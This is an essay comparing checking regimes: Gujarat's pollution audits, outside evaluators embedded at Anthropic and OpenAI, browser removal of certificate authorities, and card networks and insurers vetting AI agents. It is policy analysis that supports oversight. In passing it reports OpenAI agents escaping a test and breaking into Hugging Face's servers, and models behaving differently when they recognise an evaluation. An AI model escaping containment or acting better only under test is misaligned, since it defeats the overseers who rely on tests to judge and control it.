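Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to file an audit every year. An audit firm visited three times, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

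But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 ($800). Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

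The study covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, 233 of them under the reform. The researchers randomly assigned each reform plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

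In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the cost of the audits.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning that this might happen, so the rechecks could show how they reported when they thought nobody would check.

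### Fewer false passes and less pollution

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to rechecks | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | about 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reform | about 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, 29% of readings were false passes. Auditors reported boiler dust at between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while rechecks found only 19% in that range. An auditor making up a reading would have reason to pick one that passes without looking suspiciously clean. Licensing and rotating auditors had not prevented this, which is another warning about Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators.

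The reform cut false passes by about 80% without replacing the auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at a reform plant than at a plant that paid it directly, so the firms that filed false reports knew how to file accurate ones.

The reform plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per liter. The legal limit was 30, and plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191. Many of those plants would therefore still have been far over the limit.

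Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator issued a closure notice or ordered its power cut off over 70% of the time. For readings below one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

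Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including an incomplete estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't establish how much each contributed. Some indirect evidence supports two of them. Reported pollution at reform plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realized someone might check there too.

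The researchers argue that each part would be weak alone. An auditor who is paid more but not rechecked can keep the money and go on inventing numbers. Plants can still look for a lenient auditor if there are rechecks but no random assignment. And an auditor who is assigned at random but paid $300 can't afford to take the samples.

The reform did not improve coverage, as around 30% of the plants filed no audit each year under either system. Two years may also be too short to show how people would learn to cheat. For example, the colleges that did the rechecks could eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

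### The same rules for a registry

Under random assignment, a publisher that wanted a "verified" badge for its agent would no longer choose the evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random costs almost nothing, but an evaluator needs time to learn how a complicated agent works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, so a registry might keep the same evaluator on an agent for two or three years. The registry's operator could write this arrangement into its listing terms, but publishers who disliked it could move to another catalog, so a regulator or a group of large buyers would be better placed to impose it.

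A central pool would collect a fixed fee from publishers and pay the evaluators. The cost depends mainly on how many products the pool covers. A thorough review costs $200 in the earlier worked example. At that price, reviewing the 67,453 skills that ClawHub listed at the end of May would cost $13.5 million, far too much for a free catalog. Reviewing the 1,000 most installed skills would cost $200,000. If the operator takes a commission on sales, someone else should hold the money, because otherwise the evaluators would still have a client with a reason to want favorable reviews.

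In a blind retest, a second evaluator would test a random fifth of the listed products without seeing the first evaluator's results. This would add about 20% to the testing bill, or $40,000 for 1,000 skills. Blind retests are probably the best place to start, because an operator can retest the skills in its own catalog without anyone's permission. The results would show how often the first evaluator missed a problem that the second one found, but not how often both missed a problem.

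Paying evaluators for accuracy need not cost more overall because, as in Gujarat, it can move money from careless evaluators to careful ones. Whoever holds the payment pool could introduce it. The bonus should depend on how closely an evaluator's results match the retest, because evaluators paid for each problem they found would report too many.

A registry would also need something like the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off electricity. A catalog can refuse to list an agent, and a company with a control plane can block the agent's access to files. If a bad result has no consequences for the publisher, more accurate evaluations won't make its agent safer.

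### Why an agent is harder to measure than a chimney

Gujarat limited dust to 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two competent people sampling the same chimney would usually get similar readings. Nobody has set a comparable limit for how often an AI agent may leak a file, and an agent can behave differently each time it does the same task.

If an agent leaks a file in 2% of its tasks, an evaluator who watches 50 tasks has a 36% chance of seeing no leak (0.98⁵⁰). If two honest evaluators each watch 50 tasks, there is a 46% chance that only one of them finds the problem. A registry that docked the other evaluator's pay would be punishing bad luck. With 300 tasks each, the chance of a disagreement falls below 1%, but the testing costs six times as much. A cheaper solution is to judge evaluators on their average record over many agents.

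An agent may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions the organization's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behavior. Similarly, Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their filters for the day. Unannounced retests help with both problems, but a model might still recognize an artificial task.

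### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently started to let outsiders examine their models and safety practices from inside the company. This raises the same question of who controls the checker, though these evaluators don't check registries. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

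Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it does | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto a report |
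| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff study for four months whether models work against their developers | OpenAI can ask for redactions; extra conditions apply to what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
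| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyzes the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

In every case, the AI company chose its evaluator. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

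Payment seems to be less of a problem than in Gujarat. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is less clear who pays for the other work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence, but a company that might later sell to OpenAI still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

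An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose the access it needs to do its work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points out that METR has a small staff and that, by METR's own account, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

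Random assignment would stop AI companies from picking their own evaluators, but there are few evaluators to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only five organizations can evaluate advanced models and two have conflicts of interest, only three could be assigned. Funding would be easier to find than evaluators. Apollo Research's pilot amounts to 24 person-months of work, or $800,000 if each person costs $400,000 a year, and rechecking a fifth of it would add $160,000. A government could require companies to pay this into a pool, or the companies could agree to do so voluntarily.

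### What the evaluators can tell the public

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

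Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It notes almost no redactions that were important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since the earlier report was about misbehaving agents and the later one was about research methods that competitors would want to copy.

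Even with the redactions, readers learned something Anthropic had not told them. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. But outsiders can't check the calculation, so they have to trust METR much as buyers have to trust an auditor.

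OpenAI's terms are tighter in some ways. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as explaining that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access may leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

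Critics say this is much less than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise, but welcomes the program because the company started it voluntarily.

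### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from a plant's outlet pipe with little help from staff, but an evaluator at an AI company has to search through thousands of documents and experiments and depends on employees to point out what matters. A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate to help.

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

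The researchers gave their side in an open letter and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

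OpenAI disputes this. Kelvin Chan (2026) of the Associated Press reported on 9 October, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company was not more specific.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly when the information is embarrassing.

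Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research the following month won't do much to reassure employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly.

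Before the work starts, a company and its evaluator could agree in writing on what employees may share and with whom. They could also let employees approach the evaluator in confidence, while keeping the company's right to redact secrets from the published report. This would cost very little. An evaluator could make these terms a condition of taking part, but it would have to be willing to decline the work, and the company could then choose another evaluator.

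## Web certificates: when browser makers removed the firms they relied on

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on those companies for access, so they have little power over them. On the web, certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, depend on the browser makers that check them. Their certificates are of very little use unless the main browsers accept them. Since 2011, browser makers have stopped accepting certificates from several authorities, including one of the largest.

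### How a browser decides whom to trust

Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi could send customers to a copy of their bank's site when they type in the bank's address. A certificate makes this much harder. It is a small file that links a web address to a public key and carries a certificate authority's signature. The browser checks that the site holds the matching secret key, which the copy doesn't have.

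Before signing, the authority checks that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking it to post a random number on the site. The authority keeps its most valuable key, the root, offline and uses it to approve intermediate keys, which sign websites' certificates day to day.

Each browser relies on a list of trusted roots. If a chain of signatures leads from the site's certificate back to a root on the list, the page opens. Otherwise, the visitor gets a full-page warning. The list is in effect a registry of certificate authorities. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each keep one and can remove any authority from it. They require regular audits, which the authorities pay for themselves, much as Delve's customers did. But the authorities get their income from websites and pay the browser makers nothing for a place on the list.

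Any listed authority can sign a certificate for any address. Even if a bank chooses its authority carefully, a thief can impersonate the bank with a certificate from a careless authority it has never dealt with. Much of the harm from a bad authority therefore falls on people and companies that are not its customers.

### DigiNotar

In June 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and later issued more than 500 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the ones it found, but didn't warn the browser makers. It missed a certificate for Google's sites, and somebody then used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

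An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack in late August by asking on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Google had programmed Chrome to accept only certain authorities for Google's own sites, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. The browser makers began removing DigiNotar within about two days. Mozilla at first continued to trust certificates linked to the Dutch government, then dropped those too. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

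The discovery owed a lot to luck, because the attacker had targeted a company that also made a browser. If the attacker had impersonated a small bank instead, its customers would have seen no warning, and nobody outside DigiNotar could look up which certificates it had signed.

### Public logs of every certificate

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to fix this. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add it. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates that lack these timestamps. A bank can search the logs for its own address, or pay a service to do it, to find any certificate it didn't request.

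The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The operator computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint summarizes the whole log. Altering any entry would change that final fingerprint. To prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one, the operator needs only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

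An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it can no longer keep that certificate secret and have Chrome accept it.

### Symantec, Entrust and the removals of 2025

In 2015, Symantec had issued roughly 30% of the web's valid certificates. That September, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec said its employees had made the certificate during testing, and it fired some of those employees. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec said only 127 were faulty.

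In March 2017, Google proposed to withdraw its trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. It completed the last stage in October 2018, three years after the first discovery. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in the company.

Entrust's faults were less dramatic. In 2024 it issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked required information, then failed to revoke them by the deadline because replacing them would have inconvenienced its customers. Entrust and outside reviewers discussed this and other lapses in Mozilla's public incident files. Google announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, and the change took effect in November. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, early in 2025.

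In May 2025 Google made a similar announcement about Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google (2025) cited a pattern of worrying behavior over the previous year. Its policy requires an authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it. The cutoff applied to certificates issued after 31 July (Unmitigated Risk, *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*), so the two companies had about two months' notice.

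### Keys that anyone could guess

The most recent case began with a much more basic mistake by eMudhra, one of the few Indian authorities that the main browsers trusted. In April 2025 it created eight intermediate keys. The secret half of each should have been a random number with about 10¹¹⁵ possible values, but it had only 256. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes recovering all eight, one of which was the number 4, on a laptop in less than a second. Anybody could use six of the keys to forge a certificate for any website, and the other two to sign software.

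A researcher, Wayne, reported the eMudhra compromise on Saturday, 17 October 2026, and proved it by signing a message with each secret key, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Mozilla got the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google blocked them in Chrome the same evening. Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

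The flaw had lasted 18 months and two independent audits had missed it, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Sectigo had also vouched for the keys with one of its own roots. The certificates were public, but they looked normal, and the only way to find the fault was to try guessing the keys. A fault that anyone can verify in a second may therefore go unreported for 18 months if nobody thinks to check.

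eMudhra announced within days that it would leave the business. Google kept asking how it had handled its other keys. The answers did not satisfy the team that manages Chrome's list, whose notice, Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), set a cutoff of 16 November for new certificates from eMudhra's last root in Chrome. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Microsoft withdrew its trust too, after the revocation of eight more eMudhra authorities.

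| Authority | Who found the fault | Time to removal | Cost to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A Gmail user in Iran | About two days from the user's post | Bankruptcy |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Google and an independent researcher | Three years from the first discovery | Sale of the business for $950 million and a stake in the buyer |
| Entrust, 2024 | Entrust and outside reviewers | Over four months from Google's announcement | Sale of the business |
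| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Google cited a year of problems | Two months from Google's announcement | Loss of Chrome's trust in new certificates |
| eMudhra, 2026 | An independent researcher | Hours for the eight keys, 30 days for the last root in Chrome | Exit from the business |

### Why the browser makers acted

Google lost no commission when it removed Symantec, whereas Apple gives up its share of the revenue when it removes a popular app. Having no fees to lose probably made it easier for browser makers to remove certificate authorities, but they also needed a reason to spend years investigating them.

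Browser makers acted partly because their users were exposed. A forged certificate lets a thief read a Chrome user's email, and the user can reasonably blame Chrome for accepting it. Google had a more direct interest too, because the false certificates from DigiNotar and Symantec included some for its own sites. Its loss share, as defined in the earlier worked example, was unusually high. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mozilla has no email service to protect and was just as quick to block eMudhra's keys. But Mozilla belongs to a nonprofit foundation, so its conduct is weaker evidence about the profit motive.

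The evidence was public too. Helme could confirm the eMudhra report without asking anyone's permission, while outsiders still can't determine what Delve's auditors did before signing. Mozilla handles such cases in files that anyone can read, including *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026). If a browser maker ignored a proven fault, its competitors and the press could see that it had.

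This openness also helps with a conflict of interest. Google runs its own certificate authority and Mozilla helped to found Let's Encrypt, so both could gain from removing a rival authority. Outsiders can at least compare the stated reasons with the evidence and check whether other browser makers reached the same conclusion.

Finally, removal hurts a certificate authority because it can't sell certificates to ordinary websites once Chrome rejects it. But its owner may lose much less than the authority does. Symantec's shareholders kept most of the value of the business by selling it, and eMudhra got only 1% of its revenue from these certificates. eMudhra's shares still fell by more than 40% in four days, according to Moneycontrol's *eMudhra Share Price* (2026), so investors evidently expected the damage to spread to the rest of the company.

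### Large authorities and small ones

Removing an authority also breaks websites, and users may blame the browser for that too. If a browser maker suddenly removed an authority that served 30% of sites, a person who visits 50 different sites a week would see about 15 warnings a week and might well switch browsers. If the authority served 0.1% of sites, the same person would see one warning every 20 weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026), eMudhra first estimated that its customers had about 30,000 certificates to replace. At that scale, few people would have noticed the removal.

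The table fits this account, since Symantec was by far the largest authority and took by far the longest to remove. But the authorities removed fastest also posed the most urgent dangers. DigiNotar's attacker was already intercepting email, and anybody could guess eMudhra's keys, whereas Entrust's customers faced little immediate risk. No large authority has had its keys leak, so there hasn't been a fair test of this account.

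Browser makers have since made removal less disruptive. Chrome can keep accepting an authority's old certificates and reject only those with a log timestamp after a certain date. The authority can't backdate a certificate to get around this, because the timestamp comes from the log's operator. Websites can then wait until their certificates expire to switch authorities. This makes the threat of removal more credible against a large authority, although it doesn't help when a thief may already hold the keys.

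The same power can worry people who have done nothing wrong. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that Chrome will stop trusting every authority key of one common type on 15 March 2027. Affected websites have a little over three months to replace their certificates. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*, Google also removed three DigiCert roots in July 2026 only because it now requires separate roots for websites. These rules may well be sensible, but a handful of companies, most of them American, can impose them on the whole web. India's technology ministry defended eMudhra and complained of "fear mongering" on social media, but India had no authority over the decision.

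Browser makers also control only their own browsers. Programs such as curl and Python, which developers use to fetch data, often carry their own lists of roots. By default, they don't check the public logs or look up whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Helme warns that such programs could keep trusting eMudhra's keys until someone updates them. AI agents often connect to other services through this kind of software, so an agent may accept a forged certificate that its owner's browser would reject.

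A web certificate shows only that whoever runs a site controls its address, so a fraudster can easily get a valid one for an address that looks like a bank's. Browser makers can enforce this guarantee partly because it is so narrow.

### A trust list for agent registries

Some researchers want to build a similar system for agents. The most complete design comes from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. They work mainly at Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages China's .cn addresses. In 2015, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC after a company it had authorized issued false ones for Google's sites.

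In their design, a central "Agent Root" keeps a list of approved registries. A developer who registers an agent must prove control of the web address it claims. The registry then issues the agent's credentials and records the registration in a transparency log. Search services offer only agents from approved registries, and the operator of the Agent Root can revoke a registry that turns malicious. The prototype registered an agent in 58 milliseconds on average, so speed isn't an obstacle.

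A log of this kind would help against impostors. OpenClaw could have searched it for its own name and found publishers posing as official, instead of waiting for a security company to find their 23 skills. But an agent has to check the log only if it chooses the second of three security levels, so an impostor would look for agents that use the first. Chrome avoids this problem by requiring log timestamps from every ordinary website.

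Public records alone don't accomplish much. Under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, anyone can register an agent or post feedback about one, cheaply and without permission. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey with figures updated to September 2026, counts 530,266 registrations and 505,567 pieces of feedback. The feedback came from only 21,872 addresses, an average of about 23 pieces each, and one person can control many addresses. The survey concludes that these entries prove that a record exists, but not that it means anything. Nobody has the browser makers' role of reviewing the evidence and refusing to deal with those who fail.

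The company that makes an agent could play the browser maker's part by programming the agent to install skills only from registries on its list, and dropping any registry that missed too many planted malicious skills. Its users would suffer from bad skills, so it would have some of Google's reasons to be strict. It should not charge registries for a place on the list, because removing a large one would then cost it money. A company that also runs a registry, as OpenClaw does, would be judging itself, so it would need to publish its evidence as Mozilla does.

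Such a company would find skills easier to judge than agents that run on a developer's own servers. A bank can recognize from a log entry that it never requested a certificate, but an agent's log entry doesn't show whether the agent behaves badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring agents' behavior separately.

Two other proposals would record more. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) would log updates to agents' identities as well as their creation and revocation, and *Right to History* (2026) would log agents' actions. Few companies would publish a full log of their agents' actions, since it would contain customers' data, but they could publish just the log's fingerprint each day. Police investigating a false tip would still need to know which company to ask, but that company would then have to hand over the original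 record or be caught, because an altered one wouldn't match the fingerprint.

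## Payment networks and insurers: firms that carry part of the loss

When a thief uses a stolen payment card, a bank or a shop normally has to cover the loss, and an insurer has to pay when a customer it judged safe has an accident. By contrast, a browser maker that accepts a forged certificate may lose users, but it doesn't refund the person whose bank account the forger empties. The payment and insurance industries have both begun to check AI agents.

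### Who pays for a disputed purchase

US law limits a cardholder's fraud losses to $50 on a credit card. For a debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days, but it can rise to $500 or more after that. Visa and Mastercard usually waive even the $50. Chan mentions card disputes as a case where regulation helped users when companies' interests differed from theirs.

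The card networks' rules divide the rest of the loss. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order $300 headphones from a shop's website. The cardholder reports the charge to the bank that issued the card, which refunds the $300 and reclaims it from the shop's bank through a procedure called a chargeback. The shop's bank then takes the money from the shop, usually with a fee, so the shop has lost both the headphones and the money. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as proof of delivery to the cardholder's home. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

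| What went wrong with the $300 purchase | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen card number online | The shop |
| The same, but the cardholder's bank had approved the shopper through an extra identity check | The cardholder's bank |
| The shop never delivered and went bankrupt | The shop's bank |
| The cardholder no longer wants the headphones | The cardholder, unless the shop accepts a return |

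Visa bears almost none of these losses, but it earns fees on payments and would lose business if people became afraid to use cards. It can also move losses to whoever could prevent them. In October 2015, the main card networks in the US began making the bank or the shop pay for most in-store fraud with counterfeit cards, depending on which had not adopted chip technology. This gave shops without chip readers a good reason to buy them.

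Anderson's 2001 paper offers some evidence that bearing losses makes banks more careful. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, but the loss-share model would predict this difference in fraud.

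### Registries of shopping agents

Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol after a 4,700% surge in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites. According to VentureBeat, a Visa-approved agent sends a shop its signature, tells it whether the agent is browsing or buying and whether the user already has an account there, and can also include payment details.

Visa tells shops in *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* that checking an agent's signature ensures that its request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. But the signature shows that the source is trustworthy only to the extent that Visa vetted it carefully, and it would still be valid if the agent were hijacked.

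The credit-reporting company Experian (2026) announced a broader scheme, Agent Trust, on 30 April. Experian verifies a consumer's identity, links it to the consumer's device and agent, and issues a token that confirms the identity and includes a real-time rating of fraud risk. Experian also keeps its own registry, in which each agent has a score that changes with its behavior. Cloudflare, whose network carries about 20% of web traffic, enforces the checks before a request reaches the shop.

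A score based on behavior is closer to a safety check than a signature is. If an agent's purchases often ended in disputes, Experian could lower its score and shops could turn it away. But Experian's business is fraud prevention, so the score will probably be best at detecting fraud. An agent that always books the more expensive of two similar flights might cause few disputes and still score well.

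TheCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* objects that developers can't inspect how Experian calculates a score or challenge the result. The article argues that the industry has largely solved the problem of identifying agents, while nobody has settled who answers for an agent that fails. (Its author is promoting a company that wants to fill some of these gaps.)

Suppose a cardholder asks an agent to buy one pair of $300 headphones and it orders ten. The legal cap on the cardholder's losses applies to unauthorized use, which roughly means use by someone who had no permission and whose purchase didn't benefit the cardholder. Because the cardholder gave the agent permission to shop, the bank may treat the $3,000 as authorized and leave the cardholder to ask the shop for a refund. A hijacked agent is a harder case, since the cardholder gave permission to the agent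 but not to the attacker. Experian doesn't offer to pay in either case in its announcement.

Better proof of identity could make it harder for cardholders to get their money back. A signed request and a token are good evidence that the cardholder set up the agent, and the shop could use them to contest a chargeback. That seems fair when a customer falsely denies making a purchase, but less so when the agent made a mistake. The card networks could address this by changing their rules, as they did for chip cards. For example, they could make developers pay when a registered agent exceeds its user's spending limit, and remove those who refuse.

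### AIUC-1, a certificate linked to insurance

Insurance can cover mistakes that card rules don't. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, offers standards, audits and liability coverage for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

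According to the security specialist Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the company that makes the agent chooses an AIUC-accredited auditor. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, one of the auditors, says that its job includes reviewing the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must also face thousands of adversarial prompts, which try to make it misbehave, for instance by leaking data.

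Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 test scenarios, many of them variations on the same attack. Mindgard sells testing software, and unlike Zeltser it says the auditor is responsible for the tests. A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter. One mandatory control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires outside experts to check at least every three months whether the agent makes things up. Retesting is better than a one-time review, although an agent that became unsafe the day after a test could still run for three months before the next one.

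Zeltser warns that companies can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls with documents alone. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against using an agent for cyberattacks. The controls meant to protect outsiders may therefore get some of the weakest checks. As with SOC 2, the company also chooses what the certificate covers.

Here too, the company being certified pays for all this, and AIUC has no list price. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, advertises that its conclusions are free of conflicts of interest, but its clients still choose it. Certified companies can also display the badge in the public registry of cloud services run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

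AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified agents carelessly. This is less convincing given Mindgard's account of the business, in which AIUC designs and prices the policies but a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, possibly with a bonus when claims are low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC gets a $20,000 commission plus a $5,000 bonus if there are no large claims. A $1 million claim would then cost the insurer $1 million and AIUC only its $5,000 bonus. AIUC would lose much more if repeated claims led the insurer to end the partnership, so it still has some reason to be strict.

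Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compared its role to that of the independent bodies that crash-test cars. Car insurers fund the best-known American one, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so it can give a car a bad rating without losing a customer, whereas AIUC would be failing a company that pays it. Several insurers could fund a similar institute to test agents.

### How insurance could make agents safer

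Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm to other people, and a $30,000 safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. Whether the agent's owner buys it depends on who would pay for the harm.

| The owner's situation | What the measure saves the owner | Does the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|
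| No insurance, enough money to pay the full $1 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, only $200,000 in assets | $10,000 | No |
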